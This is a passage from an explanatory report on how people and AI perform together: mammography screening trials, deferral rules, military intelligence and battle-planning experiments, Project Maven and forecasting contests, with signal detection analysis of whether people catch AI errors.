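An explanation should help people reject wrong advice if it exposes the mistake. Explanations had no average benefit in pooled experiments, though the later reanalysis suggested they might help people who also receive feedback. Results from tests with medical images are similarly discouraging.

In a pilot study of mammography, *The impact of AI suggestions on radiologists' decisions*, radiologists often looked at a heat map of the areas that led to the AI's suggestion, frequently before the suggestion itself. They made little use of numerical explanations. Error rates didn't differ significantly between the experimental groups. Radiologists were right 78% of the time when they consulted correct suggestions and wrong 72% of the time when they consulted incorrect ones.

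Berger and colleagues' 2026 analysis also covers more than 50,000 further decisions from 16 conditions in which people saw explanations. Expert dermatologists did no better with explained advice than with plain advice, but keeping the human and AI judgments separate would have improved their accuracy by three percentage points. Separate judgments were more accurate in 11 of the 16 conditions and less accurate in three. All three involved fake hotel reviews, where people working alone were right only 51% of the time and so made poor tiebreakers. The experiments date from 2019 to 2024, and none tested the kind of explanation a current AI could write.

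Results were better in the vehicle-planning experiment, where Tatasciore and colleagues varied the confidence labels and sometimes also showed how the aid had reached its recommendation, including the environmental factors it used and their predicted effects on each plan. With this explanation, students distinguished right from wrong advice better, decided faster and found the work easier.

The difference may be that students could check this kind of explanation. If the aid had misjudged the effect of a factor such as fog, they could find the mistake. A heat map on a mammogram shows where the AI found something suspicious, but the radiologist still has to decide whether it is cancer. For an imagery analyst, a checkable explanation might be a comparison with a confirmed photograph of the same type of launcher, or a measurement of the object's length.

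Even explanations that people can check can encourage them to agree with advice too often. Tatasciore and colleagues say that in two earlier vehicle experiments, the benefit came more from accepting right advice than from rejecting wrong advice. In another group's experiment, explanations made people worse at telling right advice from wrong.

### Catching errors or just agreeing more

Signal detection theory can show whether people have become better at telling right machine answers from wrong ones or are only agreeing with the machine more often. If right answers count as the target, the hit rate is the share of right answers that people agree with, and the false alarm rate is the share of wrong answers that they agree with. If both rates rise and d′ stays the same, people are only agreeing more.

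| What people saw | Agreed when the machine was right | Agreed when it was wrong | d′ |
|---|---|---|---|
| Veterinary AI at once | 96% | 38% | 2.1 |
| Veterinary AI after a provisional diagnosis | 94% | 34% | 2.0 |
| AI advice, in disagreements | 34% | 20% | 0.4 |
| No AI advice (separate tiebreaker) | 71% | 53% | 0.5 |
| Headset arrow | 89% | up to 87% | 0.1 |
| Headset picture | 80% | up to 57% | 0.7 |

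These are rough calculations from published averages, and d′ is comparable only within each pair because the tasks and the selection of cases differ between pairs. Neither changing the order of judgment nor replacing advised people with separate tiebreakers affected d′ much. The tiebreakers were more accurate because they agreed more often with an AI that was usually correct. That accuracy can be a good reason to adopt the tiebreaker rule, but the rule catches fewer of the AI's errors, which is a drawback for a safety agency that keeps people mainly to catch them.

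The headset picture and the reasoning display in the vehicle task both helped people tell right cues from wrong ones. Both gave people something to check the machine's answer against. The picture was slow to use because it didn't show where to look, so an obvious next experiment would combine it with the arrow.

People's opinions of a display are a poor guide to whether it helps them catch errors. Veterinary radiologists who saw the AI's answers at once rated them more useful than those who judged first did, and felt a greater increase in speed and confidence. Yet the two groups took about the same time and were about equally accurate. In the subway experiment, students with the 90% accurate aid gave their highest trust ratings to the version that hid every bag the aid called safe, although only one of the five measures of trust differed significantly between versions. Students using that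 version could not find the forbidden items that the aid missed, which were three in every 30.

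## Clinical trials that divide cases between radiologists and AI

Breast screening resembles an imagery analyst's search because radiologists look through thousands of images for a rare target. Fewer than one in 100 of the women they screen have cancer. A randomised trial in Sweden tested AI on this task with about 106,000 women, and it was far larger than any experiment with screeners or soldiers.

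Unlike most searches, screening also has the advantage that many missed targets come to light later. An *interval cancer* is one that doctors diagnose between one screening and the next. Not all interval cancers result from mistakes in reading the earlier mammograms. In *Retrospective evaluation of interval breast cancer screening mammograms by radiologists and AI*, Subelack, Morant and colleagues (2025) went back to the earlier mammograms of 119 women with interval cancers, and radiologists could see signs of cancer in only 37 cases.

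### How the Swedish trial divided the work

Two radiologists normally read each mammogram in European screening programmes. *Artificial intelligence-supported screen reading versus standard double reading* (Lång, Josefsson and colleagues, 2023) reports on the Swedish trial, which compared this with reading supported by Transpara, a commercial AI system. The AI gave each mammogram a risk score from 1 to 10. Mammograms scored 1 to 9 went to one radiologist, and those scored 10, about 7% of the total, went to two.

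The radiologists could see the score as they read. For scores of 8 to 10, the AI could also mark suspicious areas. The software hid these marks at first, and radiologists were told to switch them on only at the end of their reading. The AI separately flagged the riskiest 1% of mammograms. Radiologists were supposed to recall the women with flagged mammograms for further tests unless the alarm was obviously false. They could refer any difficult case to a meeting of two radiologists.

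A radiologist read every mammogram, and the AI's score determined only how much human attention each one received. Radiologists could also use the score to judge how common cancer was among the mammograms they were reading. In the first 40,000 women of the AI group, radiologists found one cancer for every 14 mammograms with a score of 10, and one for every 5,000 with a score of 1 to 7. The researchers hoped that knowing the scores would make radiologists more willing to recall women with high scores and less willing to recall those with low ones.

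### What the trial found

The main results are from *Interval cancer, sensitivity, and specificity comparing AI-supported mammography screening with standard double reading* (Gommers, Hernström and colleagues, 2026). The counts of false alarms and readings are from *Screening performance and characteristics of breast cancer detected in the Mammography Screening* (Hernström, Josefsson and colleagues, 2025). Brackets show 95% intervals.

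| | With AI | Two radiologists |
|---|---|---|
| Women | 53,043 | 52,872 |
| Cancers found at screening | 338 | 262 |
| Hit rate | 80.5% (76.4–84.2) | 73.8% (68.9–78.3) |
| False alarms | 772 | 765 |
| Interval cancers per 1,000 women | 1.55 (1.23–1.92) | 1.76 (1.42–2.15) |
| Readings by radiologists | 61,248 | 109,692 |

The hit rate, which doctors call sensitivity, was significantly higher with AI (p = 0.031), while the false alarm rate was about 1.5% in both groups. That corresponds to a rise in d′ from about 2.8 to 3.0. The AI group also had 44% fewer readings.

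The result for interval cancers is less certain. They were 12% less common with AI, but the 95% confidence interval ranges from 35% fewer to 18% more. The researchers had decided in advance to accept up to 20% more, so the trial passed its main test, but it did not show that AI prevents interval cancers.

The hit rate can also rise without any fall in interval cancers, because it is the number of cancers found at screening divided by that number plus the interval cancers. Screening found 76 more cancers in the AI group, which would have raised the hit rate to about 78% even if AI had prevented no interval cancers. The published rates imply only about 11 fewer interval cancers in that group. If the two groups had similar numbers of cancers to begin with, most of the additional cancers found would not have caused symptoms before the next screening. Finding them early is useful if they would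 have become dangerous, but harmful if it leads to treatment that a woman never needed. Hernström and colleagues report that 53 of the 76 were invasive, and that the AI group had no more of the lowest-grade non-invasive cancers than the other group.

AI-supported reading found 20% more cancers than double reading among the first 80,000 women and 29% more in the whole trial. Hernström and colleagues suggest that the radiologists may have learned to work with the AI, since they found out which of the women they recalled had cancer. This would fit the hypothesis that human-AI teams need feedback, but the increase from 20% to 29% is small enough to be due to chance.

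### The missing score for the AI alone

The trial compared a human-AI team against two radiologists and never let the AI decide alone, so it shows augmentation but can't establish complementarity. This is a strong form of augmentation because most mammograms in the AI group had one human reader instead of two.

The published figures allow a rough estimate of how the AI would have done alone. Among the first 40,000 women in the AI group, the team found 244 cancers, 208 of which the AI had given a score of 10. The interval cancer rate implies that the team missed about 62 more, and Lång and colleagues cite earlier research in which the same version of the AI gave a score of 10 to 45% of such cancers. An AI that recalled every woman with a score of 10 would therefore have found about 236 cancers, slightly fewer than the team, and raised about 2,640 false alarms, compared with the team's 617.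 This suggests that the radiologists added a great deal, although they could also act on symptoms that women reported, information the AI did not have.

That version of the AI was already in use in 2021, and a current one might do better. Lång and colleagues plan to store the trial's mammograms so that researchers can run newer algorithms on them, which could properly measure how well AI performs alone.

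Another Swedish trial, ScreenTrustCAD, did treat the AI as a sole reader, though when it flagged a case, two radiologists met to decide whether to recall the woman. *Ten Years of Artificial Intelligence in Screening Mammography* (2026) reports that the AI as sole reader found 0.98 times as many cancers as two radiologists (95% interval 0.93 to 1.04), and the AI with one radiologist found 1.04 times as many (1.00 to 1.09).

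*AI-Assisted vs Unassisted Identification of Prostate Cancer in Magnetic Resonance Images* (Twilt, Saha and colleagues, 2025) compared readers alone, the AI alone, and readers using the AI. The 61 readers, from 17 countries, judged MRI scans with and without the AI's score and map of suspicious areas. Their average AUC was 0.882 alone and 0.916 with the AI, while the AI alone scored 0.947. Assistance closed about half the gap between the readers and the AI, which is augmentation without complementarity. Less experienced readers gained about three times as much as experts. A third of the 360 men had cancer, so the study did not test detection of rare targets.

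A health service may not choose the most accurate arrangement. *Economic evaluation of artificial intelligence for cancer detection in the UK breast screening programme* (2026) models several and finds that two human readers plus AI would produce the largest health gain, but that replacing both readers with AI would be the best value for money.

### Letting the AI decide only its confident cases

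A deferral rule can use the AI's own confidence, leaving a radiologist to decide only the cases about which the AI is unsure. Suppose 10,000 women have mammograms and 100 of them have cancer. The AI sorts the mammograms into three groups according to how confident it is:

| AI's assessment | Mammograms | Cancers | Found by radiologist | Found by AI | Radiologist's false alarms | AI's false alarms |
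|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Confident of no cancer | 6,000 | 2 | 1 | 0 | 200 | 0 |
| Unsure | 3,850 | 38 | 30 | 22 | 340 | 600 |
| Confident of cancer | 150 | 60 | 54 | 60 | 60 | 90 |
| Total | 10,000 | 100 | 85 | 82 | 600 | 690 |

Overall, the AI finds fewer cancers than the radiologist and raises more false alarms. But if the AI decides the 6,150 cases it is confident about and the radiologist decides the other 3,850, together they find 90 cancers (0 + 30 + 60) with 430 false alarms (0 + 340 + 90). That is better than either alone on both counts, and the radiologist reads less than half as many mammograms. However, the team misses one cancer in the first group that the radiologist would have found.

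These figures are invented, but they resemble the results of Leibig, Brehmer and colleagues (2022), in *Combining the strengths of radiologists and AI for breast cancer screening*. The researchers simulated deferral with German mammograms and the decisions that radiologists had originally made about them. At two screening centres whose images the AI had not trained on, the results were:

| | Radiologist alone | AI alone | Deferral |
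|---|---|---|---|
| Hit rate | 87.2% | 84.6% | 89.8% |
| False alarm rate | 6.6% | 8.7% | 5.7% |

In the study by Leibig and colleagues, radiologists and AI together outperformed either alone, and the AI correctly cleared 63% of the mammograms without a radiologist. No rule can guarantee that the AI's confidence will show which cases it should handle, so the researchers set its two thresholds on one set of past cases and tested them on others.

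The simulation favours deferral in some ways. It included only cancers that the original screening had found, so it can't show how the radiologist or the AI handles those that both human readers missed. It also assumed that radiologists would accept every warning from the AI. Vara, the company that developed the AI, paid for the study and employed several of its authors.

Researchers have since tried a similar arrangement with 31,301 women in Spain. According to AuntMinnie's *Mammography AI approach finds more breast cancers, reduces workload*, the AI classified low-risk mammograms as normal by itself, and two radiologists read the rest with its help. This reduced the radiologists' workload by 63.6% and found 7.3 cancers per 1,000 women, compared with 6.3 under ordinary double reading, but the share of women recalled rose from 4.8% to 5.5%. That is about six more false alarms for each additional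 cancer, whereas the Swedish trial found 76 more cancers with only seven more false alarms. Neither trial had an arm in which the AI read every mammogram alone.

The Swedish data suggest that the AI could safely have decided more cases. Among the first 40,000 women, three-quarters of the mammograms scored 1 to 7, and only six of the 244 cancers that radiologists found were in this group. Letting the AI clear the group on its own would have missed those six cancers and saved radiologists more than 30,000 of about 46,000 readings.

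### Radiologists who overrule correct alarms

When an AI and a radiologist read the same scan separately, they sometimes disagree, and somebody has to decide. Kelly, Wilson and colleagues (2026), in *Diagnostic accuracy, fairness and clinical implementation of AI for breast cancer screening*, tested Google's AI alone on mammograms from 115,973 British women. They followed the women for 39 months and counted as misses any cancers that appeared later. The AI's hit rate by this demanding standard was 54.1%, against 43.7% for the first human reader. Its false alarm rate was slightly higher, at 5.7% against 4.8%.

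*Impact of using artificial intelligence as a second reader in breast screening* (Warren, Venton and colleagues, 2026) then examined what happens when this AI replaces the second reader. The mammograms came from two of the same centres, and 22 readers, working in pairs, settled the disputed cases. In the table, "before" counts alarms from either reader, and "after" counts only the alarms that the pair upheld.

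| | Two humans, before | Two humans, after | Human and AI, before | Human and AI, after |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Cancers found at the original screening | 100% | 92.6% | 99.1% | 92.3% |
| Interval cancers | 15.4% | 5.9% | 32.4% | 8.8% |
| Cancers found at the next screening | 12.8% | 5.5% | 34.0% | 8.1% |
| False alarm rate | 8.7% | 3.5% | 11.8% | 3.2% |

The AI's main advantage was in spotting cancers that people would not find until later, and the pairs lost most of that advantage by overruling 93 of its correct alarms. In 36 of the 84 cases where the researchers knew the cancer's position, the AI had marked somewhere else, so the pairs weren't always wrong to overrule it. In another 24, however, it had marked only the cancer.

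At these two centres, the AI alone had a hit rate of about 61%, compared with 49% for the final decisions involving the human reader and the pairs. The AI's false alarm rate was also higher, at roughly 6% if these centres were typical of the five in Kelly and colleagues' study. These figures give a d′ between 1.8 and 1.9 for both the AI alone and the team, so people made the decisions stricter without making them more discriminating. This may still suit a screening programme, because it spares many healthy women further tests.

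### From mammograms to surveillance imagery

An imagery agency could copy the Swedish arrangement by having one analyst check low-scoring images and two check high-scoring ones. It could also easily tell analysts how often images with a given score contain a target, if it knew that rate.

Mammograms are unusually uniform, with the same standard views of each breast, but an AI threshold that suits one set of images can still be wrong for another. Kelly and colleagues' AI recalled 6.3% of women imaged on one manufacturer's older scanner and 10.9% of those imaged on its newer one. When the researchers ran the AI on new patients in 2023, with thresholds based on images from 2016, it recalled 11.3% and 12.3% of women at the two services, while the first human readers recalled 3.8% and 5.3%. Satellite and drone images vary much more, as the sensor, angle, season and weather change, so an agency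 would have to check its thresholds more often.

The researchers noticed the excess alarms within about two weeks. A rise in missed cancers would have taken years to appear, but biopsies, cancer registries and repeat screening would eventually have revealed many of them. An analyst who overlooks a launcher, however, may never find out. The agency then couldn't reliably measure its hit rate and would have no good way to decide which images its detector can safely clear.

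An enemy can also adapt to exploit what the AI misses, which tumours don't do. Suppose the targets in the worked example were launchers instead of cancers, and the enemy found camouflage that moved 20 of the 60 obvious targets into the group that the detector clears. Under deferral, the team would miss all 20, and its hit rate would fall from 90% to 70%. An analyst who still looked at every image might find some of them.

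Checking a random sample of the cleared images would help, but it would be slow because targets are rare. The cleared group would now contain 22 launchers in about 6,000 images. If analysts checked one image in ten and recognised half the launchers they saw, they would have about a one-in-three chance of finding none. An agency could get an earlier warning by planting images of known, newly camouflaged targets and counting how many the detector clears.

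## Experiments with intelligence analysts, battle staff and forecasters

In a search experiment, the researcher knows whether an image contains a launcher. Intelligence analysts often work from news reports, intercepted messages and informants that contradict one another, and some of those sources may be deliberately misleading. Their answer may be a probability, such as a 70% chance that an army will attack within a month. Battle staff produce plans, and several plans may work equally well.

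Intelligence assessments, battle plans and forecasts are hard to score. Researchers can compare an assessment with experts' answers, but the experts may all be wrong. They can ask officers whether a plan would work, but the answer is only an opinion until someone tries the plan. They can also check forecasts against events, but this takes many forecasts, because a forecast that gave an attack a 70% chance may have been good even if no attack came.

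An analyst and an AI may also make the same mistakes when they work from text, because one false report can mislead both.

### A poison gas attack and 50 news articles

Nitzl, Cyran and colleagues (2025), in *The use of artificial intelligence in military intelligence*, asked 30 soldiers to brief a commander on the gas attack that killed at least 86 people in Khan Shaykhun, Syria, in April 2017. The American, British, French and German governments blamed a Syrian air strike. Syria, Russia and Iran said a conventional bomb had hit gas stored by insurgents. The soldiers were taking a master's course in intelligence at the University of the Bundeswehr Munich and were not yet experienced analysts.

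All the soldiers worked from the same 50 news articles. About a third were directly useful, a third mentioned the attack in passing, and the rest only contained the words "Syria" and "poison gas". The researchers randomly assigned soldiers to work with or without deepCOM, an AI tool that answered questions typed in ordinary language and gave its sources, summarised articles, and highlighted the names of people, places and organisations. The other soldiers had the same screen with a keyword search, the opening words of each paragraph and no highlighting.

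Everyone had 25 minutes to answer 21 questions, citing a source for each answer, and then five minutes to rate the likelihood of various statements on NATO's five-step scale. To produce a marking scheme, the researchers gave the same material, without the AI features, to seven experienced military analysts, who had no time limit and took almost four hours on average.

The researchers excluded one soldier for technical reasons. Average scores for the other 29 were:

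| Questions, grouped by the answer they needed | 14 soldiers with AI | 15 soldiers without AI |
|---|---|---|
| A few words of fact | 7.1 | 4.6 |
| Longer factual answers | 5.4 | 2.8 |
| Complex or argued answers | 5.7 | 4.1 |
| Total | 18.2 | 11.5 |

The difference in total score is significant (p = 0.007) and large, with a g of about 1.0. The average g for teams compared with people alone was 0.64 in the 2024 meta-analysis.

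Nitzl and colleagues conclude that the tool helps mainly with direct factual questions, because none of the three tasks that needed complex answers showed a significant difference by itself. That is weak evidence. On two of those tasks, soldiers with AI scored about 70% more than those without it, a larger relative gain than in total score. Both tasks came late, when many soldiers were running out of time, and individual scores varied so much that a study of this size could easily have missed a real benefit.

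The soldiers with AI also gave probabilities closer to the experts'. Their average deviation was 18% smaller (p = 0.047), though the difference was significant on only two of the six tasks. They were no more confident in their ratings than the soldiers without AI.

Nitzl and colleagues don't report a score for the tool alone, so the experiment shows augmentation but can't establish complementarity. They could have obtained that score by entering the 21 questions into deepCOM and marking its answers with the same scheme. They report that when deepCOM was asked which other nations took part in the American air strike that followed the attack, it gave an answer, although there were none. It also reported signs of an explosion without poison gas, when the correct answer was that there were none. Counting the soldiers who rejected these answers would have shown whether they could correct the tool.

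The scores measure agreement with seven experts, which isn't always the same as being right. The difference matters little for a date or the name of a missile, but on a disputed question, a soldier who reasoned well and reached a different conclusion would lose points. The marking scheme also can't show whether anyone did better than the experts, and on two questions the soldiers with AI averaged full marks.

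The experiment shows that people with AI can answer more questions correctly in a fixed time, which is useful to an agency with a deadline. The researchers also suggest that AI can save time, since soldiers with the tool took 30 minutes and the experts took almost four hours, but 30 minutes was the time limit for all the soldiers, with or without AI.

One of the paper's authors works for Aleph Alpha, a German AI company. The tool is now old, and a current AI could probably answer many of these questions without help, so the score for the AI working alone would be more informative today.

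### Battle plans in under a minute

Battle staff work out which aircraft, weapons and other resources to use against each target. In 2025 the US Air Force began DASH (Decision Advantage Sprint for Human-Machine Teaming), a series of two-week experiments in Las Vegas. Software companies built AI tools for particular steps of this work, and staff tried them in simulated battles.

The Air Force designed at least two of these experiments to compare staff with and without AI. In April 2025, as Henley (2025), in *Air Force DASH sprint pioneers human-machine teaming for faster battle management decisions*, describes, staff worked through one scenario with their usual tools and then a similar one with AI. In July, staff with AI competed against staff without it, according to the Department of War's *Air Force Experiments With AI, Boosts Battle Management Speed, Accuracy* (2025). Yet the published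 results never include the accuracy of staff with AI:

| Experiment | Staff alone | AI alone | Staff with AI |
|---|---|---|---|
| April 2025, choosing a type of action | No figures | Errors on par with staff | Decisions seven times faster |
| July 2025, matching weapons to targets | Three options in 16 minutes | Ten options in eight seconds, accuracy on par with staff | No figures |
| September 2025, planning a course of action | 48% of plans valid, in about 19 minutes | 97% valid for the best tool, in under a minute | No figures |
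| May 2026, all three steps | One task in 50 to 60 minutes | No figures | Five or six tasks in the same time |

In April, all the staff used the AI second, after practising on the first scenario. Practice is unlikely to make anyone seven times faster, but it could easily hide or create a modest change in accuracy.

The July figures show why it matters how accurate staff are when they use AI. Two companies' tools each produced more than 6,000 solutions to about 20 problems in an hour, or some 300 for each problem. The Department of War mentions one case in which 70% of recommendations were valid, and says a single adjustment would have raised this above 90%. If 70% of those 300 solutions were valid, the staff would have 90 bad ones to recognise and reject. They need only one good plan for each problem, so they could do very well with such a tool, but they could also pick a bad plan because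 it looked as convincing as the rest.

Staff might catch the flaws in some of the bad plans. In The War Zone's *Air Force AI Targeting Tests Show Promise, Despite Hallucinations*, Major General Robert Claude, who helped lead the series, gives the example of a weapon with an infrared sensor that the AI proposed to use in cloudy weather. The weapon and the target could both be real, but the AI had left out a fact that made them a poor match. The headline refers to hallucinations, but that term usually means content that the AI has made up. Claude concluded that, for the foreseeable future, a human would have to check the plans.

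In September, six companies and an Air Force team supplied tools for planning tasks such as an air strike or the protection of a drifting ship. Henley reports in *Human-machine teaming in battle management* that 97% of the best tool's plans were workable and tactically sound, compared with 48% of the plans produced by American, British and Canadian staff. The Air Force published scores for the AI alone and the staff alone, but not for the two working together. Most studies of human-AI teams instead omit the score for the AI alone.

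The comparison favoured the AI in several ways. Colonel John Ohlund, who directed the experiment, explained some of them in Breaking Defense's *Air Force says AI tools outperform human planners in 'battle management' experiment*. He and his colleagues deliberately chose unfamiliar problems, put the staff under stress and gave them an hour. One participant had only two years' training and no experience of electronic warfare. Staff and AI received the same 20 or so pages of documents beforehand, but the company behind the best tool had reorganised the spreadsheets and rewritten the text so that its software could use them. A tidier briefing might have helped the staff too. The 97% is also the score of the best of several tools, and the others' scores would show how much of its lead was luck.

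The Air Force judged the plans itself, and its published accounts don't include its criteria for a valid plan or the number of plans it judged. Ohlund said that his team saw no hallucinations. Henley defines hallucinations as incorrect or irrelevant outputs, and the best tool must have produced some of those, since 3% of its plans weren't valid, so Ohlund's claim makes sense only if he meant invented content. The simulation also couldn't fully represent weather, the factor in Claude's example, so organisers introduced events such as airfield closures by hand.

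A team that started from the best tool's plans would achieve complementarity only if more than 97% of its final plans were valid. If the staff replaced one plan in ten at random, and 48% of their replacements were valid, the share of valid plans would fall to about 92%. They would improve on the AI only if they concentrated their replacements on its few bad plans. One participant, Lieutenant Ashley Nguyen, described some of the AI's outputs as "about 80% solutions" and a good starting point, so staff may well have been able to improve them. Drafting a plan also resembles the creation tasks on which pooled teams did better than on decision tasks. The Air Force could find out whether staff improve the AI's plans by having judges blindly score the AI's drafts and the staff's edited versions.

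Reports on the later experiments still give no accuracy figures. In May 2026 the Air Force linked tools from different companies, so that one identified possible targets, another matched weapons to them and a third drafted plans. DefenseScoop's *Air Force, Space Force combine multiple AI tools* (2026) gives one officer's estimate that his team completed five or six tasks in the time that one used to take. Accuracy matters more when tools depend on each other. If each of three tools is right 90% of the time and no error is corrected later, only about 73% of the final plans will be free of mistakes. *DAF Advances AI, C2 Modernization in Latest DASH Experiment* (Edwards, 2026) covers a round that ended in September 2026 and mentions data on workload but not accuracy.

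Fletcher, a journalist, reported in Military Times that observers of a separate 2025 exercise with Maven targeting software called human intuition and experience "complementary" to the AI's recommendations. The account includes no scores for the humans, the AI or the team, so it doesn't show whether the team outperformed either alone.

### Labels that were wrong as often as right

Boshuijzen-van Burken, Baker and colleagues scored the decisions of 81 officer cadets with and without AI labels in *The Influence of Vision AI on Ethical Decision-Making in Military Contexts*, published by the Australian Army's research centre. Each cadet played a gunner protecting a reconnaissance team and watched 12 video clips of about 20 seconds, in which somebody approached and then produced either a weapon or a harmless camera or phone. The cadet had to shoot if it was a weapon and hold fire if it was not.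 Some clips had correct labels of the kind that AI software would add, some had wrong labels, and some had none.

Cadets made the right decision 78% of the time. The researchers suspected that the clips were too clear for labels to matter, so they darkened and blurred them for the last 27 cadets, who were right 69% of the time. The labels made no significant difference in either case.

This is weak evidence that labels can't help. The researchers used wrong labels about as often as right ones, so the labels gave the cadets no information and were best ignored. Many cadets said they stopped trusting the labels after the first mistake, much like the volunteers who mostly relied on their own judgment when a face-matching aid was little better than chance. The blurred round was also so small that it could have missed a moderate effect.

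An accurate aid might have helped most with an oddly shaped camera. For a clear but wrongly labelled clip of a man in uniform, the researchers' statistical model gives cadets a 94% chance of deciding correctly if he held a rifle and 32% if he held the camera. Cadets would therefore shoot about two out of three such men with cameras. Boshuijzen-van Burken and colleagues nevertheless suggest that cadets hesitated to shoot. The researchers seem to have confused the share of shots that were correct, which was low, with the share of armed people whom cadets shot, which was high.

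### Professional forecasters against bots

Forecasting contests avoid arguments over who was right because everyone commits to a probability before the outcome is known. Metaculus, a forecasting platform, regularly compares a team of ten professional forecasters with a team of the ten best AI bots on the same questions. It hides the professionals' forecasts from the bots.

Wilson (2026) reports in *FutureEval Summer 2026 Results* that the professionals led by 0.26 points per question on questions from May to August 2026. A lead this small could easily be due to chance (p = 0.935). The professionals had led by 20 points in the second quarter of 2025 and by 1.25 in spring 2026.

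Metaculus warned after the spring contest that a statistically insignificant difference doesn't prove a tie, and the same applies to the summer contest. The published p-value implies a standard error of about three points, so the true gap could be around six points in either direction. Four of the ten professionals still beat every bot. But they are some of the best forecasters available, and an ordinary analyst might do much worse than the bots.

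The contest's questions were about public events in the following months, such as how many cars Tesla would deliver in a quarter. An intelligence agency's questions may depend on secret evidence and involve governments that are trying to deceive it. The contest can't show whether people or bots would answer such questions better.

In July 2026 the Forecasting Research Institute's *AI models have likely reached parity with superforecasters on ForecastBench* compared AI with superforecasters, who are people with exceptional forecasting records. This comparison is less secure than the Metaculus result, in which both teams answered the same current questions. The institute had last collected superforecasters' forecasts in 2024 and had to use a statistical extrapolation to compare them with newer AI. Good Judgment's *Not So Fast* objects to measuring improving AI against a human score from two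 years earlier. Good Judgment sells superforecasters' predictions, so it has an interest in the answer, but the institute acknowledges the problem and planned a new human round for autumn 2026.

### Do people and AI forecast better together?

Talking to an AI can improve people's forecasts. In *AI-Augmented Predictions*, Schoenegger, Park and colleagues (2024) had 991 people answer six forecasting questions with an AI assistant they could consult. People given either of two advanced assistants were 24% to 28% more accurate than a control group given a weaker model that made no specific forecasts. One advanced assistant was told to reason like a superforecaster. The other was told to be overconfident and to ignore how often similar events happen, yet it helped almost as much. When the researchers left out one unusual question, the gains were 41% with the first assistant and 29% with the second.

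It's therefore unclear how much of the benefit came from the quality of the advice. People may have gained from the facts the assistants supplied, or from having to think through the question. The comparison shows the advantage of a better assistant over a worse one, but it doesn't include people working without AI or the advanced assistants working alone.

Agencies can instead collect human and AI forecasts separately and average them, but this doesn't always work either. *The Strategic Foresight of LLMs* (2026) examined a contest to predict how new business ventures would perform. The best AI's predictions were more accurate alone than when combined with the best human's. None of the larger groups tested, whether of people, AI models or both, beat that AI. This fits the theory that giving two judges equal weight can reduce accuracy when one is much better. The study didn't test people who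 could discuss a forecast with the AI while making it.

Averaging has better prospects where people and AI are equally good, as in the Metaculus contest. Metaculus scores forecasts by the logarithm of the probability they gave to what actually happened. On a yes-or-no question, the bots' score against the professionals is

100 × ln(bots' probability / professionals' probability)

Suppose an event happens after the professionals gave it a 50% chance and the bots gave it 60%. The bots score 18.2 points against the professionals, and the average forecast of 55% scores 9.5, slightly more than half as much. If the bots had given it 40% instead, they would score −22.3, and the average of 45% would score −10.5, slightly less than half the loss. The average forecast always scores half the bots' score plus a small bonus, which grows as the two sides disagree more.

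In summer 2026 the bots' average score was −0.26, so the combined forecast needed a bonus of only 0.13 points per question to beat both teams. If the contest had about 100 shared questions, as in spring, the published p-value implies enough disagreement for a bonus of around one point, and a simple average would probably have beaten both teams. In spring the bots were further behind and the teams disagreed less. The bonus would have been about 0.4 points, but the combined forecast needed more than 0.6, so it would have scored just below the professionals.

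These rough estimates suggest that complementarity in forecasting is possible but small, and that it may not last as the bots improve. A hundred questions would also be too few to confirm a one-point advantage. Metaculus has the forecasts needed to calculate the combined score exactly.

Adding poor forecasters to a team doesn't help. According to Wilson, a team of all 274 bots scored −12.08 against the professionals, far worse than the ten best bots. An agency that averaged every available opinion could likewise lose the advantage of its best ones.

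An agency that needs a yes or no instead of a probability could use the tiebreaker rule, in which a second person decides only when the first person and the AI disagree. Berger, Analytis and colleagues (2026) tested the rule in *The hybrid confirmation tree* on six existing datasets, two of them on geopolitical forecasts. It was up to ten percentage points more accurate than a majority vote of three people and needed 28% to 44% fewer human judgments. The ten-point gain was the best result across all the datasets, which also covered skin cancer, faked videos and reoffending, so the gain in forecasting may be smaller.

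Beating three people isn't the same as beating the AI. If everyone's errors are independent and each person is right 70% of the time, the rule gives these results:

| AI alone | Three people voting | Tiebreaker rule |
|---|---|---|
| 65% | 78.4% | 76.3% |
| 75% | 78.4% | 80.5% |
| 90% | 78.4% | 86.8% |

The rule outperforms both the AI and the three-person vote when the AI is slightly better than each person. Once the AI is right more than about 84% of the time, it does better alone. Simulations by Berger and colleagues show that shared errors narrow the range in which the rule does better than both.

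Agencies could make those errors less similar by giving the analyst and the AI different evidence. *LLM-based Agents for Forecasting and Prediction* (2026), a review of AI forecasting, reports that giving forecasters separate evidence reduces their tendency to copy one another. For example, an analyst who has spoken to an informant might improve an AI's forecast even if the AI is usually the better forecaster.

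## What the record of military use shows

US forces have used Project Maven since December 2017, in Somalia, Iraq, Syria, Afghanistan and Iran and in support of Ukraine. Most of the figures officials have released about it are about speed and the number of users. The few public accuracy figures are for the detector alone or the analysts alone, so they don't show how well analysts do with the detector's help.

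### From a yellow box to a strike

*What Is Maven Smart System, and What Does It Do?*, from the Center for Strategic and International Studies, distinguishes Project Maven from the Maven Smart System. Project Maven is the Pentagon programme, which includes the models that recognise targets. The Maven Smart System is Palantir software that shows those models' detections on a map, along with radar, intercepted signals, documents and the positions of friendly forces. In 2024 the version used by US Central Command, which runs operations in the Middle East, drew on 179 data sources.

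When a model finds a possible target in satellite imagery or drone video, a yellow box appears on the user's screen. The user can check the label, select the target, compare the available weapons by distance, fuel and time to strike, order the strike and watch the result. OODA Loop's *AI Warfare Becomes Real for US Military With Project Maven* (2024) describes a 2020 exercise in which the software picked out an old tank in satellite images and prompted soldiers to confirm it. After they did, the software sent a message to a rocket launcher.

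Maven is a decision aid, but people do less of the work than they used to. Katrina Manson, a Bloomberg reporter whose 2026 book *Project Maven* is the main source on the programme's history, discusses this change in *Project Maven and the Age of AI Warfare* (Hendrix, 2026). Her reporting from 2023 and 2024 found that people were involved at six points in the military's decision cycle. Software was replacing them at three of these points and leaving them as supervisors at a fourth. The commander still made the final decision to strike.

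Without a detector, much of the imagery would go unexamined, so even a mediocre detector is better than none. CSIS cites a 2022 estimate by the satellite company Maxar that one analyst would need 85 years to review a single day of its pictures.

### How widely US forces use it

The Maven Smart System had about 50,000 users in January 2026 and more than 100,000 by September, after the war with Iran had begun, according to a Pentagon official quoted in *More than 100K personnel use Maven Smart System* (Harper, 2026). The Marine Corps opened it to all its commands in October (Terrill, 2026, *US Marine Corps makes Maven available service-wide*).

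The Pentagon also uses the system for logistics, readiness and budgeting, according to Edwards (2026) in *Cameron Stanley*, so these totals don't measure how many people use it to judge images. Pierson notes that US agencies still rely mainly on people for imagery analysis.

### How accurate the detector has been

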